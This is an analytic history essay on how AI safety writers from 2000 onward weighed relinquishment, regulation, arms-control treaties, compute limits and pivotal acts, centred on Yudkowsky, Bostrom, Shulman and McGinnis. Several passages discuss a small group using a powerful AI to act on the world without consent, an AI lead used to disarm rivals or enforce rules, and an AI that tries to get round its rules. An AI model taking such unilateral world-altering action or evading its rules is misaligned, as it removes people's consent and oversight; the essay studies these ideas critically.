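# Pivotal acts, compute caps and pauses in AI safety thinking, 2000 to 2026

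## Who were the early AI safety community, and what counts as taking an extreme measure seriously?

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Its central concern since 2000 has been two kinds of machine, neither of which existed in 2000: artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, and superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The people who feared that such a machine could cause a catastrophe disagreed about how to respond. The options included trying to make the machine safe by design, stopping its development, limiting the computers it would need, and using one powerful AI to keep anyone from building a worse one.

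According to a common account, the field began by considering drastic measures and moved to technical research later. Testing this requires knowing who was in the field and what they said when. It also requires a standard for "serious", because the same person could suggest a worldwide ban in an email, argue against it in a paper and never fund any work on it.

### The people and the places

The early AI safety community grew out of the Extropians, whom *A double feature on the Extropians* calls "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians". Transhumanists want to use technology to radically improve the human body and mind. The group's mailing list started in 1991, and its members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. Most of them wanted powerful technology to arrive.

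Yudkowsky then started narrower lists. The first, in the spring of 1999, was for "Singularitarians", people who hoped to bring about smarter-than-human intelligence. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to pool their "time, brains, influence, and money" and named the Extropians list as the parent. The first email on the second list, SL4, followed on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. SL4 stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale that measures how far an imagined technology is from what a person finds familiar. In the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant recalls that AGI was the big subject there and that members argued over whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous, and eventually convinced the participant.

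On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki, its stated purpose on its US tax form until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The first organisation in the field therefore set out to build the technology it worried about. For years it did little beyond supporting Yudkowsky's research. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) still described it as "too small to carry out all the needed research ourselves", although it was growing. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) credits Michael Vassar, a former president, with nearly doubling the budget between 2009 and 2011, and with building a local community in New York, where discussion had mostly been online.

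The institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006. It sold the conference to Singularity University in December 2012, and in January 2013 it announced a new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to avoid confusion with the buyer (MIRI, 2013). Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later became a large funder of the field, says the institute made technical research its primary focus in 2013. This does not support the common account, because the earlier activities Open Philanthropy describes were public writing, influencing intellectuals and co-hosting the Summit, none of which is a drastic measure.

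The second organisation was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 with money from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its first researchers (Sandberg, 2024), FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director in its early days. They spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement. For most of the 2000s, then, probably only a handful of people were paid to think about AI catastrophe. AI became a main subject at FHI only around 2011, after the AI chapter of a book that Bostrom had begun in 2009 outgrew the rest. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, and closed in April 2024.

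The unpaid audience was much larger. In November 2006 FHI helped start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote about rationality and the future. LessWrong, a public forum that opened in 2009, grew out of Yudkowsky's posts. When a member later suggested closing SL4 for good, he estimated that LessWrong was about a thousand times more active, though the ratio was so high partly because SL4 was nearly inactive by then.

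Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, took shape in Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Ord was also a senior researcher at FHI. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* says that ties between effective altruism and AI safety strengthened in 2013. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. It held an influential conference on AI in Puerto Rico in 2015, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million in its first round of grants that year. In 2023 FLI published the open letter that set off the public calls for a pause.

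These places had many people in common. Bostrom advised the Singularity Institute. Hanson was a research associate of FHI, and Anders Sandberg, who wrote FHI's history, had been an Extropian. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk and wrote two chapters for the book Bostrom co-edited on that subject. If three of these organisations took the same view of a ban, that is weaker evidence of a broad consensus than it looks, because many of the same people were talking to each other in all three.

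"Early" here means 2000 to 2014. Timelines Wiki ends the early period at the end of 2012, when the field began to separate from transhumanism. The end of 2014 is a better cutoff for a history of drastic measures because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that year and much more money and public attention followed. The years 2015 to 2021 form a middle period, and from 2022 the debate turned towards restriction.

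### The ideas they worked with

Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" for the early AI safety community's overall goal. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines it as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. This definition describes outward behaviour and leaves the internal design open. By 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues were emphasising stability, and wanted benevolent motivations that would survive the AI's self-improvement.

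An AI that rewrites its own code might make a million changes in a row, and none of them can be allowed to be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and colleagues use Gandhi to explain why the AI's goals should survive these changes. If Gandhi were offered a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want people killed. An AI that can correctly foresee the effects of its own changes should protect its present goals in the same way. If that is right, adding a conscience to a hostile AI is the wrong approach, and the difficulty is finding, among all possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly in the first place. Most of this work was later called "alignment", the technical problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers or humanity intend.

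The urgency came from the idea of a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence too fast for people to respond. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had proposed that a machine able to improve itself would keep finding further improvements, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Every improvement makes the AI better at AI research, but the easiest improvements come first, so returns may diminish. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that the rate of improvement was hard to estimate but still expected it to be high, partly because there might already be enough cheap hardware to run many fast copies of the first capable program. Hanson expected a slower, more gradual takeoff.

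In a hard takeoff, the first project to succeed may settle the outcome, and a law written in response to the first visible trouble comes too late. In a slow takeoff, governments can watch, react and correct their mistakes. The measure someone prefers often follows from which takeoff they expect.

The last idea is compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI. People measure it either as a rate, in operations per second, or as a total number of operations, which is the rate multiplied by the running time. The two are easy to confuse. A machine that performs 10^15 operations per second and runs for 10^7 seconds (about 116 days) performs 10^22 operations. A machine ten times slower reaches the same total in a little over three years. A legal limit on the speed of machines therefore still allows an owner to do a large job slowly. A limit on total operations covers slow machines too,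 but someone has to keep track of what each machine has been running.

### Three measures and four grades

A pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's prospects, for example by preventing anyone from building a hostile superintelligence. Writers usually imagine a small group carrying it out with a powerful but limited AI, affecting the whole world without needing anyone else's consent. The term's meaning has since broadened, and writers have argued over it.

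A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computing power anyone may own or use for AI. Governments impose it on computer owners whether or not the owners agree, but a worldwide cap needs the consent of the states that would have to enforce it.

A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI beyond a stated level, whereas a ban has no end date. Developers can agree to a pause among themselves, or governments can order one over their objections. A global pause needs the cooperation of states.

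How seriously people took an extreme measure depends on whether they mentioned it, analysed it, recommended it or organised for it. Suppose a town floods every few years. If somebody says at a public meeting that the whole town could move uphill, they have mentioned the idea. An engineer who works out what the move would cost and whether the hill has water has analysed it, and may well conclude that it is hopeless. If the council advises moving in a report, it has recommended the move. If residents raise money, hire a manager and start buying land, they have organised for it.

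The early record has examples of each grade. In October 2000, someone on a mailing list suggested that a frightened society might set "Turing Police" on AI researchers. Atkins, the director of a two-month-old institute, dismissed the idea in an email, *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, asking whether the government would "watch every line of code that every hacker on the planet types in". That exchange was only a mention and a retort. The following year, Yudkowsky, the institute's main thinker, examined and rejected both regulation and relinquishment (the computer scientist Bill Joy's term for deciding not to develop a dangerous technology at all) in *Creating Friendly AI*. Each has its own subsection with a minus sign in the heading, and together they take up about five pages of a work of more than 270.

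A measure can reach a higher grade without meeting all the lower ones. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who argued with Yudkowsky for years, recommended regulating AI but offered very little analysis to support it. Yudkowsky had challenged him to name one specific regulation in enforceable detail. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that unsafe AI was very likely without regulation, and did not claim to "have all the answers" on how to regulate it. The clearest early example of the fourth grade is Friendly AI, which had a registered charity, donors and paid staff from the first years.

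The choice of standard can change whether the early community counts as having taken a measure seriously. It took almost everything seriously by the lowest standard, since almost any idea will come up in fourteen years of open discussion. Under the highest standard, a single email counts for nothing, though even one salaried campaigner counts for a lot. Many disputes about this history are about which standard to use. Wei Dai, a veteran of the early lists, later claimed that the field had been united against seeking a pause. He was talking about what people advocated, so old messages discussing bans do not refute him.

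### What the record can show

The evidence consists of list archives, papers, forum posts, tax filings, memoirs and some internal documents that came out years later. It is unusually rich for so small a group, but it has gaps. A commenter on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* notes that the later of two Extropians archives starts about a year and a half after the earlier one ends. The SL4 list was selective by design. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics over rehashing basics. A newcomer's plea to ban AI may have counted as rehashing. The same message announced the list's first live chat, and *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes how much of the discussion then moved to chat.

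Memoirs fill some of the gaps, but Sandberg warns that his history of FHI "will not be unbiased, nor complete". Internal documents are better evidence of private opinion because their writers were not addressing the public, but somebody chose which ones to release.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Yudkowsky and several collaborators worked on the technical side of Friendly AI from 2005 to 2007 and published almost none of it, partly because they feared speeding up AGI. According to Timelines Wiki, MIRI made nondisclosure the default for its research in 2018. Gaps in the record are therefore poor evidence about what these people believed, though they are better evidence about what they organised. A campaign for a pause or a compute cap has to persuade legislators and the public, so it leaves petitions, payrolls and press coverage. If nobody can find any, there was probably no sizeable campaign.

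That inference fails for pivotal acts, because a group preparing to use a powerful AI on the world without asking would look, from outside, much like a group doing AI research. Hibbard saw this difficulty by May 2006, when he asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the Singularity Institute meant to build AI before any other organisation and "take over the world before governments have time to react". If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design except through government action?

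## Why did the first AI safety writers reject calls to stop AI?

In April 2000, three months before the Singularity Institute was founded, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building with single atoms and molecules) could make humans an endangered species. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, an engineered germ, a microscopic machine or an intelligent robot might copy itself, so one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited damage.

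Joy proposed relinquishment, even if that meant giving up the search for some kinds of knowledge. AI was only one item on his list, under robotics. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, presented Joy's essay to newspaper readers in Princeton as a challenge to technologists to consider the morality of their work. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that the advances were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight would be a better response than relinquishment.

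Kurzweil's opposition is unsurprising because he was an optimist about technology. Yudkowsky thought AI could exterminate humanity, but he still opposed Joy's remedy because he expected it to make extermination more likely.

### The case in *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He rejected regulation and relinquishment, but marked "selective support" with a plus. Selective support means picking the technology you like and trying to speed it up.

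Yudkowsky began by arguing that humanity had no safe option. Bostrom had listed eleven sudden ways in which intelligent life from Earth might die out, in order of probability, and badly programmed superintelligence was fourth. Avoiding AI would still leave the other ten. Yudkowsky therefore asked in what order humanity should face its dangers, and above all whether AI should come before or after nanotechnology. He argued that a Friendly AI could work on defences against nanotechnological weapons while refusing to work on the weapons, whereas mastering nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe. He concluded that Friendly AI should come first, and that slowing it down would be a mistake even if AI were more dangerous than nanotechnology.

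He next compared AI with the growth of computing power. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations per second, and that figure doubled every couple of years. Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line that was far above the human level but slowly sank as computers improved. The best AI projects were peaks below the line, and AI would arrive when the line reached the highest peak. The intelligence needed to work out a theory of Friendliness would not fall, because he thought that depended on understanding rather than raw computation. If AI came early, only brilliant people could build it, and they could probably make it Friendly as well. If it came late, less able people could build it, but Friendliness would be as hard as ever. With enough hardware, any good hacker might build an AI, and with a machine a thousand times as powerful as a human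 brain, somebody might create one by accident.

Yudkowsky argued this point more carefully than any other in the chapter, but his argument has a gap. The difficulty of Friendliness may not change as computers improve, but people can still make progress on a hard problem if they have more years to think. A law could in principle forbid building AI but leave theorists free to work, which would give them those years. Yudkowsky did not consider that version. He expected any ban to "completely cripple" the spread of Friendly AI theory through universities.

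He first distinguished between making a technology rare and preventing it entirely. Opponents of cloning or genetically modified food succeed if they keep the technology rare, and he conceded that a strong enough backlash could keep human cloning secretive and expensive. He called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic", meaning that a single working example could change everything, so relinquishment would fail if anyone ever built one.

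Joy had written that "we" must give these technologies up, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. He argued that a humanity united enough to decide against AI could more easily end world hunger. At most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. But computing power would keep growing, bringing AI within reach of the countries that had refused the policy, then of factions, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". He wanted anyone who hoped to halt that growth to abolish nuclear weapons first, as a test case, since those have few or no civilian uses.

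World hunger is a poor comparison. Ending it requires rich countries to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to others, whereas a government that believed AI would kill its own citizens would have a selfish reason to hold back. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Nobody has abolished them, but only nine states have them, partly because of treaties and diplomatic pressure. Joy's own precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, so this precedent supports Yudkowsky's position at least as much as Joy's.

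Yudkowsky also thought that an unsuccessful campaign would do harm. If activists spread the idea that AI is evil, researchers and the public would find it harder to take Friendly AI seriously. If activists won enough power to start banning AI, the remaining projects would move out of public view, and the lead would pass to rogue states or fringe groups that cared less about Friendliness. He added, without offering evidence, that advocates of relinquishment would probably not plan for failure, because people who feel threatened run from a danger even when a small change of course would be safer.

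The objections to regulation were different, and most were about competence. Yudkowsky was counting on the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who he thought were most likely to handle Friendliness well. He expected Congress or a committee of eminent scientists to enforce whatever sounded plausible to them. Every compulsory design feature he had heard proposed was something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He considered such features useless, because an AI that wants to get round its rules has already gone wrong. He thought a review board could do some good if at least one leading project were even less competent than the board, but it would also impose its ideas on all the others.

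Yudkowsky also thought a law requiring AI to be Friendly would be hard to enforce. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code made of cleanly separated parts. A programmer who does not understand the idea will write code that only looks modular, and an inspector would have trouble telling the difference. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI if obeyed and also let a court verify that it had been obeyed. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge a project as a whole.

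A guarantee is a very high standard. Laws don't guarantee that aeroplanes are safe, but governments still regulate them because ruling out some bad designs is worthwhile. The objection also doesn't apply to a ban. An inspector needs a correct theory of Friendliness to enforce a rule about how to build AI, but only needs to find out who is building it to enforce a ban. Yudkowsky's case against regulation is therefore independent of his case against relinquishment.

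That left selective support, which needed no minimum of political power because every additional supporter helps a little. The institute was already practising it. Besides running its own project, it tried to win over other projects and spread Yudkowsky's paper as widely as it could. He expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of an AI, so a careful project would be only slightly slower than a careless one.

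The weak point of this position is that supporters of Friendly AI may speed up AI in general. A commenter on *relitigating the race to build friendly ai* discusses an account in which Yudkowsky introduced Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, to the investor Peter Thiel. The commenter, who was not around at the time and was partly playing devil's advocate, attributes such effects to Yudkowsky's loud warnings about superintelligence rather than to his attempt to build a Friendly one. Even if this is right, the objection still applies to the policy of 2001, which included winning over other projects and publicising the subject.

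### The exchange with Eugene Leitl

Six weeks before Yudkowsky released the final version of *Creating Friendly AI*, Eugene Leitl argued on the Extropians list for delaying AI. He thought anything big, fast, powerful and growing exponentially, with an agenda of its own, was dangerous whatever that agenda was. He called trying to build it a terrible idea even without certainty of disaster. He thought Joy was right but asked for less than Joy had: "just hold the horses until we're ready."

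Yudkowsky replied on 30 April 2001 that nobody could eliminate existential risks (risks of extinction or of permanent ruin for humanity) and that the task was to minimise them. People who cannot tolerate any such risk, he wrote, will prefer a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk to a certain 20% risk. The sum is simple:

0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%

Trying to escape the danger altogether would leave humanity with almost three times the risk of going ahead. *Creating Friendly AI* gives a similar example, in which trying to escape has a 5% chance of success and a 95% chance of leaving humanity with a 90% risk. The total risk is 85.5%, again compared with 20% for going ahead.

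The calculation is correct, but its result depends on the numbers used. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to stop AI succeeds and removes the risk, *f* the risk if the attempt fails, and *r* the risk of going ahead without trying to stop. The attempt has a total risk of (1 − *p*) × *f*, which is lower than *r* whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *r*/*f*. With Yudkowsky's 20% and 60%, trying to stop is safer if its chance of success exceeds two thirds. The first row of the table uses the figures from his email, and the second uses those from *Creating Friendly AI*. The other rows show what happens as going ahead becomes more dangerous.

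| Risk of going ahead | Risk if the attempt to stop fails | Chance of success above which stopping is better |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 66.7% |
| 20% | 90% | 77.8% |
| 40% | 60% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 60% | 16.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 0% |

Yudkowsky made up the figures to illustrate a mistake in reasoning, and they illustrate it well. A person who treats a 20% risk and a 60% risk as the same disaster will choose badly. But Yudkowsky also said that this mistake was the emotional driver behind Joy's position. Joy could have reached the same position without making any mistake, by thinking that going ahead was nearly as dangerous as a failed ban. Two people who both reason correctly can disagree about relinquishment if one puts *r* at 20% and the other at 50%.

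The argument depends mostly on the claim that a failed attempt would triple the danger, from 20% to 60%. Yudkowsky had reasons to think that failure would raise the risk, such as secret projects run by rogue factions, but none of them is a basis for estimating by how much.

The example also treats a halt as either a complete success or a failure, whereas Leitl had asked for time. Yudkowsky's calculation would count a slowdown that delayed AI by ten years and then collapsed as a failure. Yet if researchers learned a great deal about Friendliness during those years, the risk afterwards could be lower than 20%. On the other hand, the example favors Joy by assuming that a successful halt leaves no risk. If nanotechnology and other dangers still left a 10% risk, the attempt would need an 80% chance of success instead of 67%.

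Leitl had asked whether slowing down was too much to ask. Yudkowsky answered that it was, unless Leitl could explain why slowing down reduces risk in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it increases risk. This was a fair demand, because Leitl's message gave a strong reason to fear AI but did not explain who would do what with the extra time.

### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

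Five years later, Yudkowsky turned his complaint about "we" into a general classification. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) shared drafts of his two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom co-edited, and asked readers of SL4 and several other lists to report any gross mistakes. The chapter on AI, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", came out in the book as Yudkowsky (2008). MIRI also hosts the draft in Korean, as *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*.

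The chapter sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough determination, talent and money to do a particular job. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the member states of the United Nations. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, because a few defectors can wreck it.

Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable, though he noted that people keep proposing them. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but that they take decades and need luck, and that history books make them look more successful than they are by leaving out the many movements that failed. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing politics worldwide.

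He then applied the classification to technology. Speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, while slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian and difficult. Halting one altogether tends to require unanimity, which makes it impossible, because a single holdout can break the halt. With AI, the holdout could be anyone. A government that wants to prevent nuclear proliferation can guard plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw material of AI is already in people's phones, watches and dishwashers. The missing ingredient is knowledge, which nobody can guard in the same way.

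Yudkowsky thought a majority of careful researchers would be enough if the first AI could not do catastrophic damage by itself and if many Friendly AIs could protect people against a few hostile ones. He saw these conditions as facts about AI that people could not decide by voting. If both held, he could imagine useful laws, such as requiring researchers to publish their Friendliness strategies or penalizing those whose AIs cause harm. This position is milder than his 2001 verdict, and it suggests that much of his opposition to regulation came from expecting a hard takeoff.

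He thought it more likely that the first AI to cross some threshold would settle the outcome. A single group would then have to make that AI Friendly at the first attempt, before anyone else built one to a lower standard. Only that group would have to succeed, but the task would be extremely difficult. He preferred to plan for this harder case because the plan should also work in the easier one. There was also a hopeless case, in which a single AI could destroy humanity and no AI could prevent people from building more. People would then keep building AIs until one destroyed humanity.

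The chapter's argument is less opposed to a pause than its word "impossible" suggests. Yudkowsky classed halting AI as a unanimous strategy but slowing it down as a majoritarian one, which is hard and slow but does sometimes succeed. Leitl's request to wait until people were ready was much closer to slowing down. Even a full halt needs agreement only from those able to break it. That would be hundreds of millions of people if every computer owner could build a superintelligence, but if only five companies could, it would be those companies and their governments, which is a hard but familiar kind of negotiation.

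Yudkowsky did consider using extra time to wait for smarter humans and let them solve the problem. He rejected this because he thought that by the time anyone could scan a human brain neuron by neuron, run the copy on a computer and improve it, computers would be far more powerful than an AI needs, and someone would probably have built an AI already. He thought leaving Friendly AI alone would help in a small range of cases, and would make no difference or do harm in a large range. He wasn't very confident in this view, and said he might change jobs if an easier and safer route through human enhancement turned up.

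By then he had also changed his mind about hardware. In 2001 he had argued against slowing computing relative to other technologies, since that might let nanotechnology arrive before AI. In 2006 he considered the growth of computing power harmful, because it makes AI easier to build without making Friendliness easier. He joked that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. He now agreed with Joy that some technical progress was bad for humanity, but still thought nobody could stop it.

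In the institute's 2010 paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and colleagues briefly answered Joy's suggestion of global regulation and restriction. They replied that well-designed AI could bring equally enormous benefits, including the end of many diseases and a lower risk of nuclear war. They added that these benefits, together with the competitive advantages of AI, would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. This was a judgement, since they gave no analysis of enforcement, and "difficult to enforce" is much weaker than the 2001 wording, "implausible to the point of impossibility". The paper also recommended research on methods of international cooperation, as a way to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win.

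### How the premises have fared

In 2026 the most capable AI systems come from a few companies that spend billions of dollars on data centres, and no lone hacker has built a comparable one. The early writers' expectation that one would is the most important failed prediction in their case against a halt, because it was the reason for treating everyone as a potential defector and for fearing that a ban would hand the lead to fringe groups. A state can hide and pay for a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but a fringe group cannot easily do either. The prediction may yet come true in a weaker form, since the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling and people can already download models that they could never have trained. A halt would then become harder to maintain every year, though not impossible to begin.

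Yudkowsky was right that more computing power would let people build AI with less understanding. Companies now train systems whose inner workings they cannot fully explain, and more computing power has not made those systems easy to make safe. The institute lost some of this insight for a time. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that faster hardware alone would not solve.

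He only assumed that the brightest researchers would lead and would know how to make their AI Friendly. Talent has mattered, but so has money. He had foreseen that if money mattered too, safety would depend on how widely a workable theory of Friendliness had spread among researchers. Nobody has such a theory yet. He estimated that Friendliness would add less than a tenth to the work, but he based this on his own theory, which no one has used to build an advanced AI.

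The argument about order also looks weaker in hindsight. Hurrying made sense if self-replicating nanotechnology was likely to arrive at about the same time as AI. Twenty-five years later no one has built it, so delaying AI by a decade or two would not have exposed humanity to the danger Yudkowsky most wanted a Friendly AI to deal with. He could hardly have known this in 2001, when many Extropians expected nanotechnology soon, but he relied on that expectation without defending it.

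States have competed over AI much as he and his colleagues expected. The United States and China both treat it as a source of economic and military power, and neither wants to stop alone. This supports the 2010 claim about treaties, but it supports the 2001 claim less well because rivals have sometimes limited weapons they both feared. No major country has tried to ban advanced AI, so the effect of a failed ban on the risk is untested.

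Many people in the field seem to have adopted Yudkowsky's conclusion without checking these premises themselves. *The problem of graceful deference* argues that the field put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build AGI, because so many people deferred to him or to the community without saying so.

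## Which bans, treaties and global controls were studied before 2015?

Yudkowsky had argued against a halt, but between 2002 and 2014 several writers, including some of his colleagues, still considered military force, arms-control treaties, worldwide surveillance and an AI that would police all other AI. Most preferred something milder than a ban, although one endorsed a measure harsher than anything Joy had asked for. They often started from different premises.

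### Choosing the order of inventions

Yudkowsky had taken his list of ways humanity could die out from Bostrom, who published the finished paper, *Existential Risks*, a year later (Bostrom, 2002). Bostrom's main proposal for reducing these risks was differential technological development, which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against other technologies. He doubted that anyone could block a feasible technology forever, but he thought people could affect how fast it arrives and which technologies arrive before it.

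*Differential technological development*, a forum post, collects Bostrom's writing on the idea, including his examples. In biotechnology, he thought governments should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, they should have defences ready before many independent powers can attack, because stopping a technology from spreading is extremely hard once many people have it. He also wanted to promote surveillance, which would make necessary regulation easier to enforce.

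By the same reasoning, Bostrom wanted superintelligence early. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, he thought it should come before nanotechnology, and he also expected it to give useful policy advice. He added that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. That is a weak reason to hurry, since those dangers may be smaller if people have longer to prepare. The principle alone can't settle whether to speed AI up or slow it down, because Bostrom considered AI both a danger and a protection.

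The paper's harshest proposal was to stay ready for pre-emptive action as a last resort. Bostrom imagined a laboratory that has just built a general assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Plans for self-copying weapons are already on the internet, defences are much harder to build than the weapons, and other laboratories are close behind. He hoped most countries would accept temporary limits on assemblers, with thorough monitoring. He thought a coalition should press the others to comply and, if persuasion failed, threaten or use force, even against a country that had attacked nobody. He argued that going ahead without regulation was an act of aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

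Bostrom said that any force should be no greater than necessary, and that it might be right to compensate the people of the country attacked. But he did recommend attacking in that situation, and he wanted the public to accept the moral case beforehand, because democracies would otherwise wait for a demonstration of the danger, which might leave no survivors. His example was nanotechnology, and he did not propose attacking AI projects. Still, the argument would apply to any project that could kill everyone, provided the attackers were right about the danger. Bostrom's scenario assumes they are right, so it leaves out the hardest part of the decision, which is judging whether the danger is real.

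Bostrom came back to global controls in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about the chance that some future invention will destroy civilisation by default. He argued that this chance gives some reason to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, but left open whether doing so would be desirable all things considered.

### Would rival states agree to restrain AI?

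Carl Shulman, who worked with the Singularity Institute, approached AI as an arms-control problem. People who expected regulation to fail had sometimes cited failed efforts to stop nuclear proliferation. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined where the nuclear comparison does not hold. Shulman and Stuart Armstrong (2011) concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate.

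One reason for the larger gain is that a small lead in AI could become a huge military advantage. A country that gets better drones slightly early gains little, since its rivals can deter it with older weapons. But if AI greatly speeds up research, a rival that trails by only a few months may be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm a nuclear power safely. The first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. With gaps like those, the first country to have an intelligence explosion could make its monopoly permanent.

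Developing AI could also be catastrophic before anyone uses it as a weapon. The nearest nuclear precedent is the worry among Manhattan Project scientists that a test might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations showed to be extremely improbable. History therefore offers little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a real risk of destroying the world. Shulman and Armstrong saw a collective action problem, in which everyone bears the risk of an accident but the winner gets most of the benefit. A race would also favour whichever government was most optimistic about the danger or least bothered by it.

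They thought states would need strong evidence of very high near-term risks before banning AI outright, because ordinary progress in AI brings large economic and humanitarian gains. An agreement to keep developing AI under stricter safety rules and share the benefits among all powers is less demanding than a ban. They thought it might be highly beneficial if it could prevent a race.

Inspection was the main obstacle. They shared Yudkowsky's view that AI, unlike a bomb, needs no rare material that a government can guard. Inspectors would therefore have to carry out "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers" throughout every member country. They would also have to catch a violation before it succeeded, because while other countries can punish a state that secretly builds a nuclear bomb, a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough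 to ignore them.

Shulman and Armstrong suggested a way out of the race. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone and "go slow" from then on. This resembles a pivotal act, but the restraint would begin only after the race had been won. Shulman also co-wrote the institute's 2010 paper with Yudkowsky and others, and it cited his work when listing ways of avoiding an arms race as a subject for research.

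The law professor John McGinnis saw the same obstacles but was more pessimistic about a ban. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) argued that a ban by the United States alone would give rogue nations more reason to develop AI. He also doubted a global agreement would work, since Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it is to persuade rogue nations to give up nuclear weapons. International institutions could not verify a prohibition on nuclear weapons, he argued, and one on AI would be far harder to verify because AI can be developed in many ways, colleges can afford the research, and people can do it "in a garage". He doubted that a country could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

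He also argued against Joy's suggestion that scientists swear something like the Hippocratic Oath. Many would refuse because they did not share Joy's fears. Governments that wanted AI for defence would not let their scientists keep the oath, and private industry would pay them well to break it. Even a sincere scientist would struggle to keep it, since nobody can predict which discoveries will matter.

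McGinnis wanted the American government to pay for Friendly AI. He thought officials did not know enough to write requirements for it or to define the finished product, so they could not offer a prize for reaching it either. He proposed that panels of computer and cognitive scientists choose among research projects, as the National Institutes of Health do in medicine. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results. He differed on government involvement from the Singularity Institute, which he read as wanting the government to stay out. He thought that if friendly AI kept a head start in computing power, it could help find ways to prevent dangers from other AI.

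McGinnis's confidence in this plan depended on a low estimate of the danger. He called the fear of uncontrollable machines overblown, arguing that AI would not inherit an evolved will to power and that indifference to human welfare is easier to correct than malice. He wrote that programmers could make an AI weigh human values, citing *Creating Friendly AI*, which describes a programme of research whose methods nobody had shown to work. If building safe AI is much harder than he assumed, his grants still look sensible, but they no longer make a treaty unnecessary.

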